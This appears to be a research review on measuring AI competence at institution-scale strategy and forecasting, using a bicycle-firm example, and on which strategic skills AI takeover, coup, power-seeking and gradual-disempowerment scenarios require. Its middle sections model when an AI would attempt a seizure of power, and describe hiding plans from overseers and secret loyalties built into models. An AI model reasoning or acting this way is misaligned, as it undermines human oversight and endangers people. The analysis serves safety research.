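# Measuring AI competence at institution-scale strategy, planning and forecasting

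## What strategic competence at the scale of an institution means

Strategic competence is the ability to reach a goal over time, under uncertainty and with limited resources, when other actors respond. A firm needs it to enter a market, and a government needs it to negotiate a treaty. Institution-scale problems such as these are normally handled by a firm, an agency, an army staff or an expert team because they are too much for one person. Researchers now test how much of this work artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Most tests use large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write, work through problems and operate other software. The results matter to organizations that may hand decisions to such systems. They also bear on human disempowerment, the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, because some disempowerment scenarios assume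 AI that can outplan human institutions.

The idea of a machine that makes business decisions dates back to at least 1943. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) recounts a lunch at Bell Labs that year at which the mathematician Alan Turing told Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that he was not interested in a powerful brain, only a mediocre one like that of a telephone company president, which could take in facts about prices and decide whether to buy or sell. Chess, which later became the best-known test of machine strategy, is a poor stand-in for running a company. Csaszar and colleagues point out that chess has a fixed objective, whereas a firm acts on ambiguous and incomplete information in a changing environment and cannot check its judgment until long after the choice. Even chess research has no agreed standard for showing strategic competence,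 as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) notes in mapping the different evidence accepted in studies of people, engines and language models.

### Skill at a task and skill at strategy

Suppose a firm that makes electric bicycles for private buyers is deciding whether to sell cargo bikes to delivery companies. One rival already has most of that market. Much of the work for this decision is tasks such as building a cost model or summarizing the rival's published accounts. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary materials, and somebody can check the result the same day. An AI system could do all of these tasks expertly, and the firm could still make a bad decision.

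In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish strategic competence from task skill by whether other agents respond. Strategic competence includes anticipating those responses, allocating resources, revising plans and adapting when the first actions fail. They treat the distinction as analytical and accept that the two may overlap. They also caution that a strong result on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or execution, and that several moderate abilities can still produce effective action in a suitable workflow.

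In *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (2018), the management scholars Michael Leiblein, Jeffrey Reuer and Todd Zenger argue that a decision is strategic when it is interdependent with the firm's other current decisions, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with decisions at other times. They reject importance as the criterion. Replacing the bicycle factory's roof may cost a fortune, but no rival's choice depends on it. Entering the cargo market is interdependent with the design of the bike, the rival's prices and next year's borrowing. In their *Special Issue Introduction* (2018), they describe a taxonomy by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that includes "hyped" decisions, which managers wrongly call strategic, and "hidden" ones, which are strategic but not recognized as such. Hiring a head of sales away from the rival could easily be a hidden one.

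Most AI tests remove this interdependence, usually for good practical reasons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organization METR is unusually open about what its tasks omit. A program scores every answer, which leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgments. No task involves another autonomous agent, either as a partner or a competitor. Few tasks require the system to conserve a scarce resource, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same until the system acts on it. The bicycle maker's decision differs in all these ways.

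### The parts of the skill

The market-entry decision breaks down into six kinds of work.

Most plans start with forecasts of events. A firm might need to predict whether cities will restrict diesel vans and how many cargo bikes couriers will buy in three years' time, though it has little influence over either. Csaszar and colleagues define strategic foresight as accurate judgment about uncertain, high-stakes outcomes before they unfold. They regard it as a foundation of strategy because advantage comes from either foresight or luck, and a firm can only work on its foresight.

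Predicting the effects of one's own choices looks similar but is harder to check. A forecast of how many bikes couriers will buy can be compared with actual sales. A forecast of how many more they will buy from a firm if it opens repair depots involves two futures, only one of which will happen. Past data can mislead, since firms with many depots may sell more bikes simply because they opened depots where sales were already strong.

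The rival will also act. It may cut prices, or lock the largest couriers into five-year contracts before the newcomer has a product. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which presents a competitive game environment for language models, argues that outcomes against an opponent depend on anticipation, adaptation and long-horizon planning as well as on correct individual decisions. Anticipating opponents includes shaping what they do. Leiblein and colleagues summarize a model by Eric Van den Steen of choices that guide or force a competitor's choices to one's own benefit. Building a plant for ten thousand bikes a year is a move on quantity, which in this model is more strategic than a move on price.

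Two sides bargain when both could gain from an agreement but they disagree about its terms. The bicycle maker needs motors from a supplier who also serves the rival. Neither side knows the worst price the other would accept, and every offer reveals something about the limit of the side making it. The firm may also have to negotiate with a bank, or find an ally among the couriers who want a second source of bikes.

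Allocating resources over time means deciding how much to commit now and how much to hold back. If the firm has cash for eighteen months, a plan that pays off in year three fails even if its logic is sound. Starting smaller, in one city, would save money and let the firm learn something, but it would also warn the rival.

The last part of strategic competence is coordinating many workers. *A Theory of Explicitly Formulated Strategy* models this problem with a group of people on a common project, each of whom knows about their own decision and little or nothing about anyone else's. Without coordination, each makes a choice that is sensible in isolation, but the choices do not fit together. The model lets one person, the strategist, gather information at a cost and announce some decisions. In equilibrium, the strategist announces the smallest set of choices sufficient to guide the rest. At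 the bicycle firm, the announcement might be "large courier fleets, heavy loads, repairs within a day". The frame designer, the battery buyer and the sales staff can each work out much of what to do from that without consulting one another.

These parts depend on one another. A demand forecast is of little use if it ignores the rival's price cut, and the firm's bargaining position with the motor supplier depends on how much cash it has left. A good score on one part is therefore weak evidence of overall strategic competence.

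### What makes a problem institution-scale

Duration is the most visible feature. The cargo-bike plan runs for years, and early choices, such as the size of the plant, limit later ones. But duration alone is a poor guide. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) observed that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. If a system could handle tasks that take a person three years, it would still be unclear whether that meant working for three years with regular feedback from a manager or doing the whole job independently.

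The number of actors matters because each one adds a set of possible responses, and because nobody holds all the relevant knowledge. Some of it is hidden on purpose, such as the rival's costs and the supplier's other offers, and some is spread among the firm's own staff. Jackson Nickerson and Nicholas Argyres, in an article that Leiblein and colleagues introduce, argue that complex problems need a group to formulate them as well as to solve them, because the knowledge involved is so broad. A superficial formulation can destroy value before anyone has made a choice. Test designers normally formulate the problem themselves and give the AI a finished question.

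Feedback also comes late. If sales disappoint in the third year, the managers will struggle to tell whether to blame the price, the motor or the rival's contracts, and by then the people who chose the price may have left. The resources at stake make this worse, since a firm that risks its cash reserve on one market entry cannot repeat it twenty times and learn from the average. A hard problem may have only one or two of these features. Correspondence chess, for example, can last for years, but it has only two players, and both can see the whole board.

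### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it needs software around it to act in the world. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a basic loop in which the system receives an instruction, calls the model, carries out the action the model selects, observes the result and repeats. An AI model that takes a series of actions with tools in such a loop is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines an agent as needing little or no human oversight while it works, and counts delegating tasks to other agents among an agent's abilities.

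The surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory, search and a working procedure. Gertler and colleagues prefer the word harness. Some engineers use the two words for different stages, but the stages overlap in practice. Gertler and colleagues list eight components, some of which concern the agent's abilities, such as its planning routine and what it remembers between sessions, while others concern its permissions. For example, an agent working on the bicycle firm's entry might be allowed to read the accounts and draft a supply contract, but need a manager's approval to sign one.

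A score therefore describes a model and its scaffold together. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% of a set of 50 mobile-software tasks with one coding scaffold and 12% with another. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the scaffold's design. Asking a model questions is also a weak substitute for watching the agent act. A model that recommends caution to the bicycle maker, for example, may spend freely once it controls the budget. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that inferring an agent's behavior from a bare model's replies assumes that behavior stays the same across different inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. Whether it does is an open empirical question.

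A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that researchers can compare systems. The score alone rarely means much to an outsider, because 60 out of 100 could be poor or excellent. Researchers therefore usually include a human baseline, which is the result people achieve on the same tasks, working alone or together.

### Four human baselines

"Better than humans" can mean at least four things, and headlines seldom specify which.

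When an AI is compared with one person, the result depends on who that person is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That is a reasonable baseline for general cognition, but the bicycle maker would learn almost nothing from it about replacing its head of strategy. Experts also differ widely. When METR compared people on real problems from its own code, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, apparently largely because the staff already knew the code. Incentives also affect the results. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours a task, yet when it scored them as it scores models, their success rate fell to 50% at tasks of about an hour and a half. METR considers that figure artificially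 low, partly because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on.

**The median of a crowd** is the middle answer when many people answer separately, without having to talk to each other. It is easily confused with the performance of the median person. Suppose five managers estimate first-year sales of cargo bikes at 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 9,000, and the true figure is 5,500. The median estimate is 5,000, an error of 500. The managers' own errors are 3,500, 2,500, 500, 2,500 and 3,500, so the typical manager misses by 2,500. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the pooled answer, so a system could be much more accurate than the typical manager and still be less accurate than the median estimate.

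Members of a working team talk, divide the work and can tell each other that an idea is bad. That should help with a problem that needs knowledge of batteries, city regulation and courier contracts. But working together can also hurt. Csaszar and colleagues cite decades of research on how hierarchy filters information and politics distorts it, so that an organization often amplifies its members' biases. Only measurement can show whether a team does better or worse than the median of the same people working apart.

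The rival in the cargo-bike market is a whole organization with money and authority. It has planners, but it also has a credit line, signed contracts, a brand and the legal right to hire people. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that cognitive capability does not automatically confer economic, institutional or political power, so an AI that matches the rival's planning team does not yet match the whole organization. It is equally hard to judge the rival's planning from its results, because a rich firm can survive a poor plan, and its results then reflect its money as much as its judgment.

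A comparison between people and models is normally considered fair if both work under the same conditions, but at institution scale those conditions can put people at a disadvantage. A manager who reads a two-page brief alone, without a telephone, has the same information as the model but has lost most of what makes a manager effective. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which a test records, and underlying competence, which the manner of testing can hide. Letting the manager use the telephone and consult colleagues makes the comparison more realistic but much harder to interpret.

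A study that compares AI with humans should at least describe the humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to give human performance statistics and disclose differences between the human and AI tests. Reports elsewhere often omit such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit for the participants. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes researchers for often using whichever humans are easy to get, such as graduate students, and concludes that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and the sample of people.

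### Three kinds of test

Researchers can ask an AI system for the probability of a real event, such as a city banning diesel vans by 2028, and use a scoring rule to measure its error once the outcome is known. The main danger is leakage. If the event has already happened, the model may recall the result from its training data instead of predicting it. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this by using thirty technology ventures that launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the training of every model in the study had ended, and by collecting predictions while the fundraising was still under way. Such a test is cheap to run with many forecasters and hard to dismiss as artificial. But the forecaster only observes events, without committing money or provoking rivals. Questions that take five years to resolve are also of little use for judging a model that its developer will replace within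 months.

In a simulation, a designer writes the rules of a market or a war, and the AI plays against programs, other models or people. Researchers can run the same opening position a hundred times, with and without the repair depots, to see the effect of that choice, which they can't do with real events. They can also study bankruptcies and nuclear crises without causing real ones. But the designer also writes the payoffs. Csaszar and colleagues object that business simulations measure performance against a known payoff structure, and so don't test foresight about truly uncertain outcomes. A game's rules can also leave no room for bargaining. The environment in *Beyond Scaling* is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so its two players have nothing to bargain over. That suits the study of direct conflict, but the bicycle maker and its rival could both profit from serving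 different couriers, or ruin each other in a price war.

Real-world trials give an agent an actual job. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the company Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small office shop with real inventory and paying customers. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate an agent's ability, and that such trials catch both errors. Benchmarks can overstate ability because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. They can understate it when a capable agent fails because of a rate limit or a badly built web form that a person could have dealt with in a minute. In a real-world trial, a person can help with such obstacles, and researchers read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a single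 score. (The boundary with simulation is loose, since Kapoor and colleagues also include long, closely observed runs inside a video game.) They expect these trials to improve construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

Competence at this scale is hard to measure. One experiment in which agents built a C compiler, a program that translates source code for a computer to run, cost about $20,000, so nobody repeats work of that kind hundreds of times. With one or two runs, luck can outweigh the difference between two models, and a single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would work. Every human intervention makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the AI. The setting also changes, so a trial next year will face different customers, and the agents may find this year's trial described online. If an agent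 ran the bicycle maker's entry and the firm lost money, nobody could find out whether the human managers would have done better, because those three years can't be replayed.

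## Which strategic skills the disempowerment scenarios require

The bicycle maker had to forecast events, predict the effects of its own choices, anticipate a rival, bargain, budget over several years and coordinate many workers. Scenarios of human disempowerment require the same skills, but to very different degrees. Researchers call such a scenario a threat model if it explains how the harm could come about and which capabilities that would take. In one threat model an AI system outmaneuvers every government on Earth, while in another no AI system plots anything.

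Strategic skill is not enough by itself for a severe loss of control, for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three conditions. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way (its "propensity"), and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A system that is excellent at strategy can do little harm if it has no access to money, computers or people, and without the propensity to undermine control it is a good adviser.

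### Takeover by a misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. In the best-known threat model, such a system seizes power because power would help it achieve almost any objective. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" at which a machine might far exceed people. One was strategizing, which covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities in pursuit of a distant goal. A system trying to seize power would need this skill to overcome intelligent opposition.

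Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, assumes less strategic skill. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his argument as being about systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means that the system makes plans, chooses between them and carries them out. Strategic awareness means that it understands the world accurately enough to see what it could gain from power over people. A system could have both and still be a worse strategist than an ordinary army staff, in which case it would recognize that power is useful but have no workable way to get it.

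To succeed, the system would also have to keep its behavior consistent with the plan for as long as the plan took. People would respond as soon as they noticed, and could revoke its access, shut down servers or warn other governments. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who proposes a scenario in which the system adapts successfully to human opposition must explain why it would have that ability.

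Some disempowerment scenarios need no list of required strategic skills because they define the AI as having them all. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. As evidence that AI does not stop at the human level, it cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional in a match to never losing one. Go is a weak guide to whether AI could learn to take over a country, because no system can practice that as a program practices Go, by playing millions of games against itself and learning the result of each.

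Critics also dispute whether AI systems would have a motive to take over. The argument that they would relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, considers the concept too unclear to have produced real predictions and thinks takeover forecasts rely on it too heavily. Sienicki and Sienicki accept mathematical results showing that the best policy in some decision models is to keep options open or to seek power, but point out that trained systems may not follow the best policy. If the critics are right, a takeover would still require the same skills, but fewer capable systems would use them for that purpose.

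### The choice whether to attempt a seizure of power

Suppose an AI system does compare an attempt to seize power with carrying on as before. Let R be the value of refraining, measured by the system's own goals, S the value of succeeding and F the value of failing. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. It pays only if that exceeds R, which means that

p > (R − F) / (S − F).

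The formula assumes that success is worth more than failure. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and refraining 60, an attempt pays only when its chance of success is above 60%. The threshold moves with what the system stands to lose:

| Situation | Refraining (R) | Succeeding (S) | Failing (F) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Refraining is nearly as good as power | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
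| Refraining is worth little | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Failure is very costly | 60 | 100 | −100 | 80% |

If the true chance of success is 5%, a system that estimates it correctly refrains in the starting case, because the attempt is worth only 5 on average and refraining is worth 60. A system that estimates 70% makes the attempt and fails nineteen times out of twenty. A system can also underestimate its chances, for example by estimating 40% when the true chance is 70%, and so refrain when the attempt is worth more.

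An error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. In the starting case, a system that estimates 30% instead of 5% overestimates sixfold but still refrains. If refraining is worth only 10, the system makes the attempt at an estimate of just 15%. Even a small overestimate can therefore lead a system with little to lose to make the attempt, while a system whose goals are well served by ordinary work would have to misjudge its chances badly.

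The risk grows with the number of systems. If a hundred systems each have a 1% chance of making a large enough mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is 63%. Copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure but means that many copies could make an attempt at once.

The required chance of success also rises if the system is averse to the means an attempt requires, such as lying or killing. If this aversion adds a penalty c to every attempt, the required chance becomes (R − F + c) / (S − F). In the starting case, a penalty of 20 raises it from 60% to 80%. A penalty of 50 raises it to 110%, so no attempt would be worthwhile.

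The formula also explains why many takeover arguments assume overwhelming capability. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, draws on Carlsmith's distinction between easy and non-easy power-seeking. Power-seeking is easy when a plan is very likely to succeed if the system tries it. When success is 99% certain, an attempt makes sense even if refraining is worth 95 out of 100. A powerful enough system might also find a plan that avoids whatever its goals weigh against. When success is doubtful, whether the system tries depends on how much it values refraining, how bad failure would be for it and how well it judges its chances.

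### Misguided power-seeking

The calculation so far treats power only as a means to some other end. Taylor argues that training can also produce systems that tend to seek power whether or not it serves their goals. He names two sources: reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more frequent, and persona selection, in which a model comes to act like one of the many characters it has learned from human writing. For a system with this tendency, the attempt itself has value. If that value is 60, the required chance of success in the starting case falls from 60% to zero, so an attempt is worth making even when it has almost no chance of success.

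Taylor's second ingredient is uneven ability. Models do very well on contained tasks with a checkable result, such as hacking, but may be poor at judging whether a particular action helps a broader plan. The difference makes sense given how developers train them. A training program can reward a successful break-in because each attempt either works or fails, often within minutes, but there is no quick way to check whether controlling that computer brings anyone closer to ruling a country.

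A model could therefore expertly carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of working. It might, for example, cut off a city's water and gain nothing from it. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from systems that seek power rationally, because it doesn't require models to be good at strategy.

Better strategic judgment would then prevent some hopeless attempts but make the remaining ones more likely to succeed. A poor score on a strategy test is therefore not reassuring if the system hacks well. But a poor strategist may also be bad at hiding, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. Taylor's three invented scenarios can show that a system could combine strong hacking with poor strategic judgment, but not how common this would be. His main recommendation is more "option control", meaning limits on the actions open to a system, which work whether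 or not the system can judge its odds.

### A coup with exclusive access to AI strategists

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a threat in which people, rather than AI systems, want to seize power. A head of state, a military official or the chief executive of an AI company gains exclusive access to systems that surpass top human experts at strategic planning, weapons development, persuasion and hacking. The systems could be perfectly aligned with the plotters, so making AI obedient would not remove the danger.

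The strategic advantage comes partly from the amount of thinking these systems could do. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each doing a month's thinking or more in a day. A few people could then put more work into planning than the whole world does now. They could use the copies to search a constitution for legal weak points, write propaganda or work out which of the AI systems already inside the state would help them. Forethought said in April 2025 that this would require capabilities far beyond those of AI systems at the time.

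In this threat model, the danger depends on how much better the plotters' AI advisers are than everyone else's. If courts, legislators and rival companies have equally good AI strategists, they can anticipate the same moves and block them. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties. A test that compares an AI system with human experts would miss this gap, because it measures the system's skill but not who can use it.

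The attempt threshold now applies to the human leader. Suppose a general thinks a coup has a 20% chance of success and would act only above 60%, because failure means prison. An AI adviser that finds a plan with a 70% chance could lead the general to attempt one. So could an overconfident adviser that reports 70% for a plan with a 20% chance, but that coup would probably fail.

A coup can also succeed with much less strategic skill from the AI. Even dictators today need soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. If a state replaces them with AI systems loyal to one person, that check disappears, and the systems only have to obey. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might order AI systems working as engineers to build it into the next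 generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones until a military deployed them. The AI would need engineering skill and the ability to pass security tests, while the human plotter supplied the long-term plan.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025 that humanity could lose control without any seizure of power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites their work for the possibility that AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people lose control.

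At the bicycle firm, the managers might first let an AI system set prices because it does this better than they can. A year later they let it choose suppliers, and then plan which markets to enter. Each step makes money. Eventually nobody at the firm understands the business well enough to overrule the system, and rivals that did the same would undercut any firm that went back to human managers. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general pattern, in which each decision can be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. People could still hold formal authority after losing their real influence.

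This process depends on organizations preferring AI systems to people, and the systems may only need to appear more reliable or cost less. It does not require a plan, concealment or an AI system that gains from the result. Strategic competence matters because it affects how far up an organization AI can replace people. With task skills alone, AI might take over the accounts department while the board still decides what the firm is for. A system that could also do the board's strategic work could displace the board.

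Delegation is also ordinary and mostly reversible. Shareholders, for example, delegate to managers and can dismiss them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way to restore it, which is hard to establish in advance. Uuk and colleagues left gradual disempowerment out of their assessment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also left it out of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, explaining that its uncertain nature did not suit their method. Such choices about scope are part of the reason evidence on gradual disempowerment is scarce.

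### How far strategy matters

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. It argues that familiar milestones such as artificial general intelligence cover too much, because most human abilities are irrelevant to a struggle for power. A machine that can't solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, can pay a person to do it. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, generals and statesmen: predicting individuals and groups, persuading people and building coalitions, delegating, and gathering resources over years while adjusting the plan. The essay claims that AI agents will not pose existential risks until they reach human level at this kind of action, and that they probably will soon after.

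Readers raised two good objections. One was that people will also have AI tools, so the best human groups will improve and the threshold will keep rising. The essay's writer accepted this but expected AI agents to be able to use many of the same aids. Another reader imagined a strategically gifted agent on a laptop with hardly any money, and doubted that humanity would have lost. The writer replied that such an agent does not qualify, because strategic action depends on the situation and includes having the resources to act. This reply keeps the claim true but makes it less useful as a warning. If the definition includes money and access, an agent that has crossed the threshold is already powerful, and a test of its judgment could not have shown when it would cross.

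Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that the difficulty of a takeover is physical. He thinks AI could defeat or deter armed forces in only three ways: by taking control of existing weapons, building its own, or convincing militaries not to fight back, for instance by threatening their leaders. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its military equipment is guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million of this equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He argues that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

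One popular view is that militaries will hand over control to AI themselves. Steckler quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes a scenario in which AI agents come to control an AI company and its future models at a time when governments and militaries may fully depend on such systems. Steckler doubts that this dependence would come quickly. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019, and every year of delay gives people more time to notice the danger.

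He grants that each obstacle could be overcome and relies on their combination. If an AI system had a 50% chance of overcoming each of four obstacles, its chance of overcoming all four would be about 6%. But that figure assumes the obstacles are independent. A system that can get past one can probably get past others, and a government careless enough to automate its drones may be careless elsewhere. The true figure would then be higher, although still below 50%.

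In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) explains why superior intelligence often fails to win wars. One reason is that adversaries learn to be unpredictable. A defender who guards one of two mountain passes at random will stop half of all attacks, however clever the attacker is. Even a strategy as successful as Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble, because French and British generals could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI system might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Weisiger also doubts that there are perfect messages that would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, a question on which negotiation and persuasion experiments provide some evidence. However, he focuses on wars between states, where each side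 has prepared defenses, and says much less about an AI system that its victims have already let inside their defenses.

How much control people hand over is therefore central to the disagreement. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that competition might force militaries to give machines control because war will become too fast for human thought. He expects the shift to take decades, so he agrees with Steckler more on timing than on direction. Nuclear weapons may be an exception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate launch decisions, partly because there is so little data on nuclear war to train a system on. It gives more weight to the risk that AI could make human leaders more likely to start a war, through arms races, miscalculation and the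 speed of events, which would not require any machine to have a strategy of its own.

On balance, the skeptics have a strong case against a sudden military takeover by a system that starts outside the institutions it must defeat. Their case is weaker against a coup, in which the plotters may already command the army, and it barely applies to gradual disempowerment.

### What the expert lists say

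In 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues compiled an influential early list of nine dangerous capabilities. Two of them, long-horizon planning and political strategy, were explicitly strategic. Political strategy meant the social modeling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence.

The corresponding table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Several of these overlap with strategic competence. Agentic capabilities include delegating tasks and reaching long-term goals despite obstacles. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want, is essential for anticipating an opponent. But no entry covers political strategy, forecasting, dividing scarce resources or judging whether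 a plan can work. The report presents the table as a selection and acknowledges that experts disagree about which capabilities a loss of control would require, and at what level.

The Singapore Consensus gives a different list, which includes hacking, AI research, and the ability to earn or seize money and computing resources. Uuk and colleagues drew another list, of eight properties, from published threat models. Some of these properties are not skills, such as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward that a system receives) and goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that fits the training situations but not later ones).

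Uuk and colleagues then rated the evidence for each property in 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Overall, they found loss of control "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They judged that the evidence leaned against situational awareness, a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. The Safety Report, by contrast, found that leading models were starting to show it reliably in tests. The findings differ partly because Uuk and colleagues applied a strict standard of proof and doubted that the positive studies had separated self-knowledge from memorized facts.

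Stix and colleagues conclude that there is no clear consensus on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller abilities make up each capability, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. For instance, researchers disagree on whether a system that spreads beyond its developer's computers must be able to copy itself. There is also no accepted way to account for combinations of capabilities, although a mediocre planner that hacks well may be more dangerous than an excellent planner that can't hack. Because of these gaps, Stix and colleagues advise governments to focus on where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. This advice is sensible for limiting harm now, but it leaves open which strategic skills researchers should test.

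### The skills each threat model needs

There is no agreed list, so matching skills to scenarios is a matter of judgment. In the table below, "necessary" means the scenario would normally fail if the AI lacked the skill. "Helpful" means the skill makes the scenario faster or more likely, or that human plotters could supply it. Coups have two columns because loyal AI soldiers need much less strategy than AI advisers. For misguided power-seeking, the outcome is a dangerous attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

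| Skill | Takeover by misaligned AI | Coup with AI strategists | Coup with loyal AI forces | Gradual disempowerment | Misguided power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Predicting the effects of its own choices | Necessary | Necessary | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Anticipating opponents | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |
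| Bargaining, persuasion and alliances | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Allocating resources over time | Necessary | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Coordinating many workers | Necessary | Helpful | Necessary | Helpful | Helpful |
| Hiding plans from overseers | Necessary | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful |
| Judging whether an attempt can succeed | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed (its absence adds to the danger) |

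## Forecasting tournaments against expert human teams

Of the six kinds of work in the bicycle maker's decision, forecasting events is the easiest to test against strong human competition. Forecasts can be scored against what happens, and the human side can include superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from two tournaments. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, and FutureEval compares a team of AI programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. The humans led both through 2025, but in 2026 the gap became too small for either tournament to detect.

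### How to score a probability

Suppose a manager at the bicycle firm gives a 70% chance that a city will ban diesel vans by 2028. Whatever the city does, one result can't show whether 70% was a good estimate, so researchers score many forecasts and take the average. The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

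Brier score = (f − o)²

The manager scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the city bans the vans and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of a ban is 70%, a forecast of f scores (f − 0.7)² + 0.21 on average. The first term is zero when the forecaster says 70%. Saying 90% to sound decisive raises the average to 0.25, the same as saying 50%. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no forecaster can reduce it. For an event with a true chance of 95%, that term is only about 0.05. A raw Brier score therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster.

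ForecastBench's superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different ones, so the benchmark adjusts each score for difficulty. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, it subtracts the market's own squared error, according to the pseudonymous analyst Dominus's reading of the benchmark's code in *The Copier Line* (2026). Suppose a forecaster gives each of two events a 70% chance and both happen, for a squared error of 0.09 each time. If the market gave the first event a 60% chance, its squared error was 0.16, and the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.07, which beats the market. If the market gave the second a 95% chance, its squared error was 0.0025, and the forecaster's adjusted score is about +0.09, which loses to the market.

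Metaculus, the online forecasting platform that runs FutureEval, compares two teams directly. If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score on that question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / human team's probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that the teams gave to its not happening. A positive score means the bots did better. Suppose the bots forecast 70% and the humans 80%. If the event happens, the bots score about −13. If it doesn't, they score about +41, because they gave that outcome a 30% probability and the humans gave it 20%.

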